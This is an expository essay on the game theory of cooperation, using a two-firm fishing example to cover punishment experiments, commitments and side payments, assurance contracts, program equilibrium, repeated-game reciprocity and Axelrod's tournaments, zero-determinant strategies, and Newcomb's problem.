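The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi (1986) ran an experiment in Japan in which participants could give to a common good and also pay into a fund for punishing low contributors. He theorised that people who want mutual cooperation, and realise that goodwill alone won't produce it, will pay for a system of sanctions even though they could leave the cost to others. The results supported his theory, and less trusting participants were more willing to pay. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 four-person groups in North America and found the same main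 results. The Americans were more trusting than the Japanese and cooperated more when there were no sanctions. He had also predicted that people in the two countries would pay different amounts for sanctions, but he found no such difference, so distrust cannot fully explain people's willingness to pay.

Sanctions do not always need a common fund. A member unhappy with what others give can often set up and enforce sanctions alone, as Ramalingam (2014) points out in *An individualistic approach to institution formation*. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used the same four-person pot as Fischbacher and colleagues and let every member sanction the others individually. After seeing what the others had given, a player could pay to assign punishment points, each of which cut the target's earnings for that round by 10 per cent.

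This new option raised contributions sharply, though it should change nothing among players who care only about money. Punishing costs the punisher, so such players wouldn't punish in the last round. Without that threat, they wouldn't give in the last round either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. *The Design of (De)centralized Punishment Institutions for Sustaining Cooperation* (Kosfeld and Riedl, 2004) reviews the results for groups that stayed together for ten rounds. Contributions fell to about 15 per cent of the endowment by the last round without punishment, but rose to 90 per cent with it. Players who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the rest received six or seven punishment points, and so lost most of their earnings for the round.

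In a later version, no two players met more than once, so punishers could not be training their future partners, yet contributions were similarly high. The option to punish changed people's best replies because enough players were willing to pay to punish free riders, a motive that the money payoffs leave out. Punishment lowered total earnings at first, but it was worthwhile once free riders learned to contribute and the others rarely had to punish them. Visibility seems to matter more than group size. In an experiment by Carpenter that Kosfeld and Riedl describe, groups of ten gave no less than groups of five, but players gave more when they could observe and punish more of the others.

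A police force differs from this kind of personal punishment because people must pay for it before they know whether anyone will break the rules. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013) compared the two arrangements in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* and found that groups came to rely on a punishment fund only when it also punished those who cooperated but did not pay into it. Solving this second-order dilemma took a separate rule, as when a state prosecutes people for not paying the taxes that support its courts.

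### Choosing the rules and choosing within them

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan based *The Reason of Rules* (1985) on the difference between choosing rules and choosing within them. This difference explains how a hockey player can skate without a helmet and still vote for a helmet rule. Brennan and Buchanan argued that when people pursue their own interests and the result is bad for everyone, the remedy is usually to reform the rules rather than hope for better people. They also thought people would agree more easily on rules than on particular outcomes. A rule lasts for years and covers many situations, so nobody can be sure how it will affect them. A fishing firm that cannot predict the size of its fleet in ten years has reason to prefer a catch limit that is fair to both large and small firms.

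This argument is weaker when the parties know how each rule would affect them. If one firm owns nine-tenths of the boats, it will want quotas in proportion to past catches, while the small firms will want equal ones. They may all prefer either rule to no rule and still fail to agree, because each side hopes the other will give way.

People may also misjudge which rules will serve them best. Scientific American's *Threat of Punishment Is Key to Cooperation* reports an experiment in which Bettina Rockenbach and her colleagues let 84 students choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. At first, two-thirds of the students chose the group without punishment, and they contributed little. Everyone could see what the members of both groups earned, and over time nearly all the students moved to the group with punishment. Each student could change rules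 without a vote by switching groups, an option that two firms in the same bay do not have.

### Are rules only equilibria of a larger game?

Some theorists would deny that anyone ever changes the game. They would say that the people who make up the harbour authority collect the charge only because doing so is their best reply to what their employers, the courts and the fishing firms do. The game theorist Ken Binmore, who takes this view, argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) that a society's rules last only if keeping them is an equilibrium of what he calls the game of life, whose own rules are facts of nature. If he is right, a new fishing quota moves people from one equilibrium to another within the same game.

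Speed limits show why this view is attractive. Hindriks and Guala note that on many North American roads with a limit of 65 miles per hour, cars commonly travel at up to 75. They suggest that the police have little reason to stop a driver for a small excess, and that drivers slow down only where they expect a fine. The effective limit is about 75 because, at that speed, neither drivers nor police have much reason to change what they do.

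*A Unified Social Ontology* (Guala and Hindriks 2014) argues that an institution is both a rule and an equilibrium. Each participant follows a rule of the form "if X, then do Y", where X is a signal that everyone can see. In the chicken version of the fishing game, the firms could agree that A sends out its full fleet in even years and B in odd years. Each would get 5 one year and 1 the next, an average of 3, and neither could gain by breaking the pattern while the other kept to it. This works without enforcement or any change to the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma the same calendar would be useless, because the firm whose turn it was to hold back would get 0 by doing so and 1 by overfishing. So even on this theory, it matters whether a rule only coordinates expectations or has to change the payoffs.

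The best reply to Binmore's objection is that the distinction depends on the model, and every model has to hold some things fixed. A firm deciding tonight whether to send out its boats has to take the harbour charge as given, but a firm planning a five-year campaign can treat the authority as another player and the charge as one of the authority's options. The test gives a definite answer in both models. Adding the authority as a player does not make A's restraint any more persuasive to B tonight.

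Hodgson (2015), responding to Hindriks and Guala in *On defining institutions*, argues that defining institutions is a different task from understanding or analysing them. One can accept that every lasting rule rests on somebody's incentives and still need to know whether a particular act has changed a particular firm's payoffs.

The larger model is most useful for judging whether a new rule will last. Suppose a patrol costs the harbour authority 1 each season and fines are its only income. Once both firms obey, patrols bring in nothing, so the authority saves money by stopping them. The firms notice, and overfishing becomes profitable again. The charge can last only if someone funds the patrols even when there is nobody to fine.

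The larger game may also have two equilibria where the smaller one has only one. If the authority patrols only when it expects firms to report violations, and firms report violations only when they expect the authority to act, then either patrolling or neglect can persist. The firms would see a prisoner's dilemma as long as the neglect lasted. A single firm would not change this by quietly holding back, but it might persuade the authority to patrol by starting to report violations, and so change the payoffs for every boat in the bay.

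## Commitments, conditional promises and payments: how one player can alter the game

Reporting violations helps a firm only if there is an authority to report to. Without one, Firm A can still change Firm B's situation by committing to a course of action, promising to respond to B's choice in a certain way, or offering B money. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) called such steps strategic moves. They work by changing what the other player expects. The player who makes one often gives up an option, so the other player has to treat the remaining options as fixed.

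### A promise to match

If A sells half its boats before the season, B knows that A can't overfish. But in the original fishing table, which is a prisoner's dilemma, B still does best by overfishing, so this commitment leaves A worse off than if it had kept its boats.

A promise that depends on B's choice does better. Suppose B decides first, and A promises to do whatever B does. B then gets 3 by holding back and 1 by overfishing, so B holds back and both firms get 3. Without the promise, B would expect A to overfish in either case, because once B has held back, A can get 5 instead of 3. B would then get 0 by holding back and 1 by overfishing, so B would overfish.

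Schelling points out that when players move in turn, the second mover has to make the promise, and it has to be conditional on what the first mover does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm that wants to start cooperation may therefore do better to promise to match the other firm's cooperation than to cooperate first.

A's promise to match includes a statement that it will overfish if B does. In the prisoner's dilemma, A doesn't need to commit to that part, since overfishing would be its best reply anyway. Schelling calls such a statement a warning, and reserves "threat" for a response the player would rather not carry out. How much A has to commit to depends on the game.

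| | A's preference if B has held back | A's preference if B has overfished | What A must bind itself to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Overfish (5, not 3) | Overfish (1, not 0) | Hold back if B does |
| **Stag hunt** | Hold back (3, not 2) | Overfish (1, not 0) | Nothing |
| **Chicken** | Overfish (5, not 3) | Hold back (1, not 0) | Hold back if B does, and overfish if B does |

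Chicken is the most demanding, because A has to convince B both that it will pass up a gain of 2 and that it will ruin the fishery even though this lowers its own payoff by 1.

If both firms choose at the same time, A can't respond to B, and Schelling concludes that only a pair of promises will work in a prisoner's dilemma. But he also gives a game in which one unconditional promise is enough. It corresponds to a bay where A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the stag hunt. Without a promise, A overfishes, so B does too, and each gets 1. If A binds itself to hold back, B gets 3 by holding back and 2 by overfishing, so it holds back and A's payoff rises from 1 to 3. A's promise is enough because B was never tempted to exploit A and only feared that A would exploit it.

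### Making the promise believable

Once B has held back, A gains 2 by breaking its word. B should believe the promise only if breaking it would cost A more than 2. Schelling describes several ways to arrange this. A player can make it physically impossible to back out, give the final decision to someone with a reason to keep the promise, or attach a penalty to backing out. Slantchev (2014) adds the manipulation of risk. Firm A might give the harbour master the keys to half its boats, with instructions to release them only if B's whole fleet goes out. It might also sign a contract that lets B sue it for 3. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company, or rely on its word, if no court could hold it to its debts.

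However, the law may not help. Two firms that agree to land less fish also push up the price of fish, and Schelling mentions that states discourage contracts in restraint of trade partly by refusing to enforce them. A penalty of 3 also does little to bind A if A has no assets a court could seize. When A promises to match B, credibility is the condition most likely to fail, because A has to keep the promise after already getting what it wanted from B.

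B also has to be able to tell whether A has kept its promise. Someone who buys a vote in a secret election can't see how the seller voted, so Schelling suggests paying only if the buyer's candidate wins. The parties to a bargain may also have to base their agreement on something they can observe instead of what they care about. Two fishing firms can count each other's boats at the quay more easily than they can count the fish landed at night in another port. But if A promises to send out fewer boats, it can keep that promise and fit larger nets to the boats it still sends out.

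Schelling also suggests paying in instalments. If two donors would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, whoever pays first risks being cheated of the whole sum. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one instalment at a time. There is still a temptation to cheat on the last instalment, though, and a donor who expects this has less reason to pay the one before it. The method therefore works best between parties who expect to deal with each other again.

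*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes Deng and Conitzer's formal version of gradual disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and each checks the other's last step before taking its own. The process can't always reach a good outcome, and working out whether it can is computationally hard in general. However, players can always achieve cooperation if they can also rule out particular ways of randomising. For example, A might commit never to overfish with a probability above 90 per cent, B might do the same, and both might then lower the limit. Fishing firms would struggle to verify such a promise, because nobody can infer a probability from one season's fishing. Conitzer and Oesterheld think the approach is more natural for software, where each side can commit lines of code in turn.

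### Paying the other firm to hold back

A can also leave its own choice open and change B's payoffs. Suppose A promises B slightly more than 2 if B holds back, whatever A does. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | just under 1, just over 5 | 0, 5 |
| **A overfishes** | just under 3, just over 2 | 1, 1 |

Holding back is now dominant for B. But overfishing is still dominant for A, which gets just under 3 by overfishing and just under 1 by holding back. Both firms get more than the 1 each they would otherwise get, and the total is 5 instead of 2. But A is buying B's share of the catch, so this isn't mutual cooperation.

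If each firm promises to pay the other slightly more than 2 for holding back, then holding back is the dominant strategy for both. The two payments cancel, and each firm keeps 3. The economist Joel Guttman proposed this kind of solution in 1978. It leaves open whether the firms would choose to make those promises.

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied that choice by adding an earlier stage to the game. The players first announce binding promises of payment, which can depend on every player's actions, and then play the game with the resulting payoffs. Jackson and Wilkie proved that the players often fail to reach an efficient outcome, meaning one with the highest total payoff, even though information is complete and contracts cost nothing.

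The fishing table shows why a pair of matching promises isn't an equilibrium. Suppose B has promised A slightly more than 2 for holding back. Instead of making the same promise, A announces that it will return any money it receives for holding back, and that it will pay B slightly more than 1 if B holds back. Returning the money cancels B's promise, so A will overfish. B expects this and holds back, because that gives it just over 1, while overfishing gives it 1. A then gets 5 less the payment, or just under 4, which is better than the 3 it would get by matching B's promise.

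Jackson and Wilkie call the most a player could secure if it alone could make promises its *solo payoff*. With two players, an outcome can survive the promising stage only if each gets at least its solo payoff. In the fishing table that is 4 for each firm, or 8 between them, but mutual cooperation yields only 6 in total, so no pair of definite promises can support it. If defecting alone paid 4 instead of 5, each firm would have less to gain from manipulating the contract. The solo payoffs would be 3 each, and mutual cooperation could survive. Jackson and Wilkie use this second table to show that the result depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order.

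Whether players make their promises in turn or simultaneously may also matter. Jackson and Wilkie argue that taking turns changes little if each player can respond to the other's promises, but *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers allow more of a certain type of efficiency than simultaneous ones.

A third party changes the result much more. Jackson and Wilkie show that with three or more players who can promise payments, any outcome at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium of the original game can be an equilibrium. The third player need not fish or have any stake in the bay. Suppose a bank takes a deposit of 3 from each firm and keeps it if that firm overfishes. The deposit works like the harbour authority's charge of 3, and B can't easily cancel A's commitment because A owes the money to the bank. But mutual overfishing is still an equilibrium too,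 so the firms have to come to expect the better outcome. And if B and the bank acted together, they could undo A's commitment.

Payments are most likely to fail because the payer would spend more than it gains. When A overfishes, B's restraint is worth 4 to A, and A can buy it for slightly more than 1. But in the four-person pot, each player gains 12 by keeping its tokens. Paying the other three to give everything would therefore cost one player more than 12 each, or more than 36 in total, and that player would get back only 8 from each contribution, or 24 in total.

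### Promises that nobody has to pay

An offer of money can change behaviour even if no money is paid. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) asked how much a reliable outsider would have to spend to bring about a particular outcome if it could only promise rewards, not fine players or remove their options.

In their opening example, two people each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. Someone alone on the fast machine gets 6, and someone alone on the slow machine gets 4. Sharing halves these payoffs, to 3 each on the fast machine and 2 each on the slow one. An outsider who wants to keep them apart promises the first person 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second person 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first person now does best by choosing the fast machine and the second by choosing the slow one, so they choose different machines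 and the outsider owes nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the lowest cost of securing an outcome is the sum of what each player could gain by departing from it alone, so the cost is zero exactly when the outcome is already an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm could gain 2 by abandoning mutual cooperation, so an outsider would have to spend 4. It would promise each firm 2 if both held back, and slightly more than 1 to any firm that held back alone. Mutual cooperation raises the firms' combined earnings from 2 to 6, so the outsider would break even only if it could collect the entire gain. In the stag hunt, the outsider needs to make only the promise to a firm that holds back alone, and it never has to pay.

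Firm A can make that promise itself. In the stag hunt, A promises to pay B slightly more than 1 if B holds back and A does not. B then does better by holding back whether or not A does, and A's best reply is to hold back too. B needs to believe only that A would pay, so it no longer matters that A would promise restraint whatever it planned to do.

In the ten-firm version of the stag hunt, where holding back becomes the best reply once six other firms do it, an insurer could promise to cover the loss of any firm that holds back when too few others do. The insurer would owe the most if exactly three firms held back. Each would get 6 instead of 13, so the insurer would owe slightly more than 21 in total, almost twice what a firm earns when everyone overfishes. If the firms can see that the insurer has this much, its promise could get all ten to hold back, and it would pay nothing. An insurer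 without enough money might end up owing more than it has.

Besides being trusted to pay, the insurer must be able to see what each player did. The second condition is harder to meet here, because a firm could collect by falsely claiming that it alone held back. Monderer and Tennenholtz also show that free promises of this kind are not generally possible when only the players themselves know what the outcomes are worth to them.

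### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract binds those who sign it only if enough others sign. Suppose A signs a contract to hold back if B also signs. If B signs, both get 3. If B refuses, neither is bound and both get 1. A risks nothing by going first, and B's best reply is to sign. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Acting separately, both clean their streets, and each values the result at 30,000. If each could make its climate gift conditional on the other's, both would give to the climate, and each would value the result at 40,000. A company makes the same kind of offer when it says it will pause AI development if its rivals do.

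Contracts are harder to make work in larger groups. If the contract for the four-person pot takes effect only when all four sign, a player who signs ends up with 32 tokens if the others also sign and 20 if any of them refuses. Signing therefore can't hurt, but a player who expects someone else to refuse has no reason to sign, so a contract that everyone would like can still fail. Requiring only three signatures creates another problem, because once three players have signed, the fourth does better by staying out.

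In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy he called a dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur promises to pay the people who signed if the contract fails. Suppose the contract needs all four players to sign. The entrepreneur charges each of them 2 tokens if they all sign, and pays each signer 3 tokens if anyone refuses.

| | If the other three sign | If at least one of them refuses |
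|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 30 | 23 |
| **Refuse** | 20 | 20 |

Signing is better in both columns, so all four players sign, and the entrepreneur earns 8 and never has to make the payment for failure. But the entrepreneur needs to know what the players want, because if one of them gets nothing from the pot and refuses to sign, the entrepreneur owes the other three 9 tokens. Any player can block a contract that everyone must sign, but if fewer signatures are required, players are again tempted to leave the signing to others.

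Matching offers depend on how much others give, rather than on whether they sign. Jackson and Wilkie mention donors to American public radio who match other listeners' gifts, and employers who match their employees' gifts to charity. In the four-person pot, a token returns only 0.4 to the player who gives it. If every player promises to add half a token for each token another player gives freely, one free token brings in 1.5 more from the other three. The pot then grows by 2.5 tokens and the giver gets 1 back, which is break-even, so with any larger match the giver gains. With a match of one half, if each player gives 8 tokens freely and adds 12 to match the 24 free tokens from the others, all the tokens end up in the pot.

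Each player also has a reason to keep its matching offer open. If one withdrew its offer, the remaining two would add only 1 token for each free token. The giver would get back 0.8, so the free token would no longer be worth giving. A lone matcher would have to add more than 1.5 tokens for each free token to make giving worthwhile, and would get back only 1 for every 1.5 it added. Matching by everyone can sustain itself, but one generous player can't start it without taking a loss.

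All these pledges depend on the parties agreeing on what counts as cooperating, and this is the condition most likely to fail. A signed contract has to specify in advance how many boats a firm must tie up and which boats qualify. B might offer to lay up boats that were already due for repair. Similarly, a matching donor can't tell whether the offer prompted a gift or the giver would have donated anyway. If the parties differ in size, they may also disagree about whether an equal or a proportional cut would fairly match A's restraint.

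### Programs that read each other

All of these arrangements need a court, a bank or some other way to make people keep their word. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz, who co-wrote *K-Implementation*, studied a way to do without one in a game played only once. Each player submits a computer program, which can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Game theorists call a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

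Conitzer and Oesterheld explain the simplest case, which other theorists had described before Tennenholtz did. Each firm submits a program that holds back if the other firm's program is identical and overfishes otherwise, so both hold back and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program overfishes and B gets at most 1. The payoffs for fishing are the same as before, but B can no longer overfish while A holds back, because A's choice depends directly on how B will choose.

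This solution is fragile, since one extra blank line in B's program would make the two programs different and lead both firms to overfish. Later researchers therefore designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Oesterheld's design uses simulation instead. With a small probability, say 1 per cent, the program holds back without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. Two such programs could in principle simulate each other for ever, but each level of simulation has a 1 per cent chance of stopping, so the chain ends after about 100 levels on average. The last level always holds back, and every level above copies that decision.

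A firm that adopts this program alone risks little. If B always overfishes, A's program holds back once in a hundred times, so A gets 0.99 on average instead of 1, and B gets 1.04. B would get 3 if it switched to the same program, so A's choice gives it a strong reason to switch. But two programs that always overfish are also an equilibrium, so B must know which program A has submitted and be free to change its own in response.

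Verification is the condition most likely to fail here, and publishing a policy isn't enough to meet it. B has to see the program that will decide for A, and no manager can have the power to overrule that program. B must also be able to work out what the program will do, which is harder for a large program or a board of directors than for four lines of code. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the theory is framed from the perspective of the people who choose the programs, and doesn't settle how a program that learns for itself would come to behave this way.

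Both firms also have to reveal how they decide. Firm A can publish its program unilaterally, but that program can't respond to B's decision procedure if B keeps it secret.

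## When the others' choices depend on yours: reciprocity and similarity

Two firms that fish the same bay every year can each see what the other did last season and respond to it this season, so they don't need to read each other's programs. Firm A's restraint can then influence Firm B's later choices, even though the payoffs of each season stay the same. Even within a single season, if the two firms reason in nearly the same way, A's choice may be good evidence of what B is choosing at the same moment, although it doesn't influence B's choice.

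### How much the future has to count

Suppose that after each season the two firms meet again with probability *w*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics is much the same if *w* is a discount factor that makes next season's money worth less than this season's, so *w* can stand for the weight on the future in general. A payoff of 3 in every season is then worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*).

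The harshest kind of reciprocity is to hold back until the other firm overfishes once, and then to overfish for ever. If A does this in the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 3 every season by always holding back. If B overfishes, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later season. Holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which means *w* ≥ 1/2.

*Tit for tat* is milder than permanent retaliation. A firm that plays it holds back in the first season and then copies whatever the other firm did the season before. B can overfish once for 5, hold back for 0 while A retaliates, and then return to 3 a season. B gets 5 over the first two of those seasons, compared with 3 + 3*w* from steady restraint. Tit for tat therefore deters this lapse only if 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, or *w* ≥ 2/3. This means the firms must expect to meet at least three times in total, compared with at least twice under permanent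 retaliation.

A real firm's *w* can fall between the two thresholds. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another season, and B is so short of cash that it values next season's income at 70 per cent of this season's, *w* is 0.63, so permanent retaliation would restrain B but tit for tat would not. Slow detection also raises the threshold. For permanent retaliation, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 if B can overfish for two seasons before A finds out.

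Even with a high *w*, cooperation is only one possible result, because two firms that always overfish are still in equilibrium. The next table shows A's total payoff when *w* is 0.9 and each firm either plays tit for tat or always overfishes.

| | B plays tit for tat | B always overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **A always overfishes** | 14 | 10 |

This is a stag hunt. A loses only 1, in the first season, if it plays tit for tat against a firm that always overfishes, but it loses 16 if it overfishes against a firm that plays tit for tat. A should therefore try tit for tat if it thinks the chance that B plays it too is more than 1 in 17.

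If A holds back every season whatever B does, B gets 50 by overfishing and 30 by holding back, so B overfishes and A gets nothing. No value of *w* would change B's best reply, because B's choice in one season doesn't affect A's choice in the next. Tit for tat also starts by holding back, so against a firm that always overfishes, A loses 1 in the first season under either strategy. But an unconditional cooperator keeps losing 1 every season, and it also gives a firm that would have reciprocated a reason to overfish.

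### Mistakes and forgiveness

Retaliation also has a credibility problem. Suppose both firms play tit for tat and B overfishes once by accident. If A retaliates, B copies A a season later, and the two take turns overfishing. A then gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If A overlooks the accident, it gets 3 every season, which is better whenever *w* is above 2/3. So in nearly every case where tit for tat can sustain cooperation, a firm would rather not retaliate the first time it is supposed to.

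Frequent mistakes lower the payoff from tit for tat. If each firm copies the other correctly 99 per cent of the time and does the opposite otherwise, two firms playing tit for tat end up averaging 2.25 a season, the same as if they tossed coins. Some forgiveness helps. Suppose A overlooks a share *g* of B's lapses, and the firms care about later seasons as much as this one. A deliberate lapse gains B 2 and then loses it 3 with probability 1 − *g*, so B profits from lapses if A overlooks more than a third of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the limit for these payoffs at 25 per cent, but its general formula, which comes from Molander, also gives a third.

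### Axelrod's tournaments

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested reciprocity by inviting people to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. He used the payoffs from the fishing table. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random. Tit for tat, which the game theorist Anatol Rapoport submitted, won the first tournament against 13 other entries. Axelrod sent those results to the entrants for a second tournament, which drew 63 programs, and tit for tat won again.

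It did so without ever outscoring the program it was playing. Tit for tat never defects first, so it can at best tie, and it may finish behind by one round in which its opponent exploited it. Its average score was high because it reached mutual cooperation with many opponents and lost little to the rest. In the first tournament, the eight programs that never defected first took the top eight places. Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to this "niceness" and to its readiness to retaliate, its forgiveness and its simplicity.

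With different random numbers, Axelrod's second tournament might easily have had another winner. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's more elaborate variant, which had routines for escaping cycles of retaliation, won another 31 per cent. The two programs averaged 2.88 and 2.86 points a round.

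The list of opponents mattered more. Knight and colleagues added newer strategies and found that the original field had been especially favourable to tit for tat. In a 2005 tournament modelled closely on Axelrod's, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all the settings they tried. Axelrod's rules also gave reciprocity plenty of time to work. In his second tournament, the announced chance of a game ending after any move was 0.346 per cent, so *w* was above 0.996, when 2/3 would have been enough. The tournaments are good evidence that a conditional cooperator can prosper among varied opponents over a long game, but the claim that tit for tat is the best way to play has not held up.

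### When everyone knows the last round

If both firms know which season will be their last, we can reason backward from it about retaliation, as we did from the last round of Fehr and Gächter's punishment experiment. Selfish firms should then overfish from the start. But people rarely play this way, and in long games of known length they tend to cooperate until the last few rounds.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt can be enough to produce this pattern among selfish players. Suppose B thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that A always plays tit for tat, from habit or principle. With 50 rounds left, B could hold back until A first overfishes, and then overfish to the end. If A does always play tit for tat, B gains 2 a round over mutual overfishing, or 100 in total. If not, B loses at most 1,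 so holding back is just worth the risk.

If A is selfish, it has reason to keep B unsure of this. Once A departs from tit for tat, B knows that A is selfish, and both overfish from then on. While many rounds remain, A does better to pass up an immediate gain of 2 and behave exactly as the habitual firm would. B may well suspect that A is only imitating that firm, but has no reason to mind as long as A keeps doing so.

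The full proof must consider every other plan the firms might try, such as overfishing now and making up later. Kreps and colleagues found that the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a limit that depends on the size of the doubt, not on the length of the game. With the fishing payoffs and a 10 per cent doubt, their formula confines defection to the last 63 rounds, leaving aside equilibria where both players would do better in another equilibrium. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the firms would cooperate in at least the first 937. With a 1 per cent doubt, the limit is 603 rounds, so the formula does not guarantee any cooperation in a game of 500. These limits are loose, as Kreps and colleagues point out, and defection may start much later.

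Even if B knows that A is selfish, A will still play tit for tat in the hope of deceiving B, as long as A isn't sure that B knows. B will then pretend to be deceived. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reaches a similar result when players are slightly unsure about the number of rounds. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour fairly well.

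The doubt gives A influence only if B believes that A might answer restraint with restraint and overfishing with overfishing. If B suspects instead that A may be an unconditional cooperator, B becomes less restrained, because the best reply to such a firm is to overfish in every round. A selfish A would therefore gain nothing by imitating one. Nor does it help if B suspects that A merely prefers mutual cooperation to being the only one to overfish, if A knows that B is selfish. B will overfish in the last round, so A will too, and the same reasoning again applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

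### What one player can enforce alone

Tit for tat guarantees A roughly the same average payoff as B over a long game, whatever B does. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that it belongs to a much larger family of strategies. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed straight-line relation between the two players' long-run payoffs. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. The following rule for A is one example for the fishing table.

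| Last season | Chance that A holds back this season |
|---|---|
| Both held back | 11/13 |
| Only A held back | 1/2 |
| Only B held back | 7/26 |
| Both overfished | 0 |

Under this rule, A's average gain over the mutual-overfishing payoff of 1 is always three times B's. If B always overfishes, both get 1. If B always holds back, A holds back in 7 seasons out of 11, so B averages 1.91 and A averages 3.73. Always holding back is B's best reply, but A gets three-quarters of the combined gain. Press and Dyson called this extortion. It works on a firm that adjusts its behavior to raise its own payoff. A firm that would rather overfish than accept these terms gives up 0.91 a season and deprives A of 2.73.

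Other rules in the family let A control B's payoff without giving B any reason to cooperate. Suppose A holds back two times in three after any season in which B held back, one time in three after both overfished, and never after B alone overfished. B then averages exactly 2, whether it always holds back, always overfishes or mixes the two in any way.

A lone player has much less power in a group. In the four-person pot, suppose everyone is giving all 20 tokens. A player who starts keeping its own gains 12 a round. If one other player responds by never giving again, the defector loses only 8 of that gain in each later round, so a single retaliator can't deter it however long the game lasts. Two retaliators would take away 16, which is enough if *w* is at least 3/4. If all three retaliate, *w* need only be at least 1/2. Retaliation also hurts anyone still giving, because no player can exclude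 another from the pot.

Christian Hilbe and colleagues extended the theory of zero-determinant strategies to groups of any size in 2014. By their algebra, a lone player in the four-person pot can gain at most six times as much as the others do on average, with gains measured from the 20 tokens each would have if nobody gave. In a group of eleven with the same return of 0.4 per token, the limit falls to one and a third times. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* likewise describes one player's control over the rest of a large group as very limited. Reciprocity in a group therefore depends on how many others will also retaliate.

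### Playing against a near-copy

Everything so far has depended on there being future rounds. In *Metamagical Themas*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985) asked whether people could cooperate in a single round without knowing each other's plans. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends, offering money from *Scientific American*. Each was to reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and the reply would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0, in dollars. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

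Hofstadter hoped for twenty Cs. He reasoned that a valid argument is valid for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. If all twenty relied on reason alone, and knew this of one another, they would all reach the same answer. The only possible results were all C and all D, and everyone preferred all C. He used the word *superrational* for people who reason this way and count on the others to do the same.

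Fourteen of his friends defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. Axelrod defected, seeing no reason to cooperate in a single round. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over it, but concluded that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Hofstadter complained that even those who cooperated did so for the wrong reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

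Hofstadter's argument establishes that perfectly rational players in the same position will choose alike, but not which choice they will make. If the dominant option is the rational one, they will all defect. To reach cooperation, Hofstadter also needs each player to treat their own choice as settling what the others do, which his friends refused to do.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already shown that this refusal is part of an older dispute. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. People who take only the opaque box usually get $1 million, while people who take both usually get $1,000. But the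 money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

Lewis then described two prisoners who may each take $1,000 or leave it. Each gets $1 million if and only if the *other* leaves the $1,000. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which taking the $1,000 is defecting. Each prisoner also faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis argued that the prediction need not come from a machine or even be made in advance. A good way to predict what someone will do is to put a replica of them in the same situation and watch. Another person in the same predicament is a replica of sorts, though often a poor one.

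Philosophers disagree about how to calculate the value of an act. *Evidential decision theory* weights each outcome by its probability given the act. If B is an exact copy of A, B will make the same choice as A, so A compares the payoff of 3 when both hold back with the payoff of 1 when both overfish, and holds back. In *causal decision theory*, an act's value depends only on what the act would cause. A can't affect B's simultaneous choice and gets more by overfishing whatever B does, so A overfishes.

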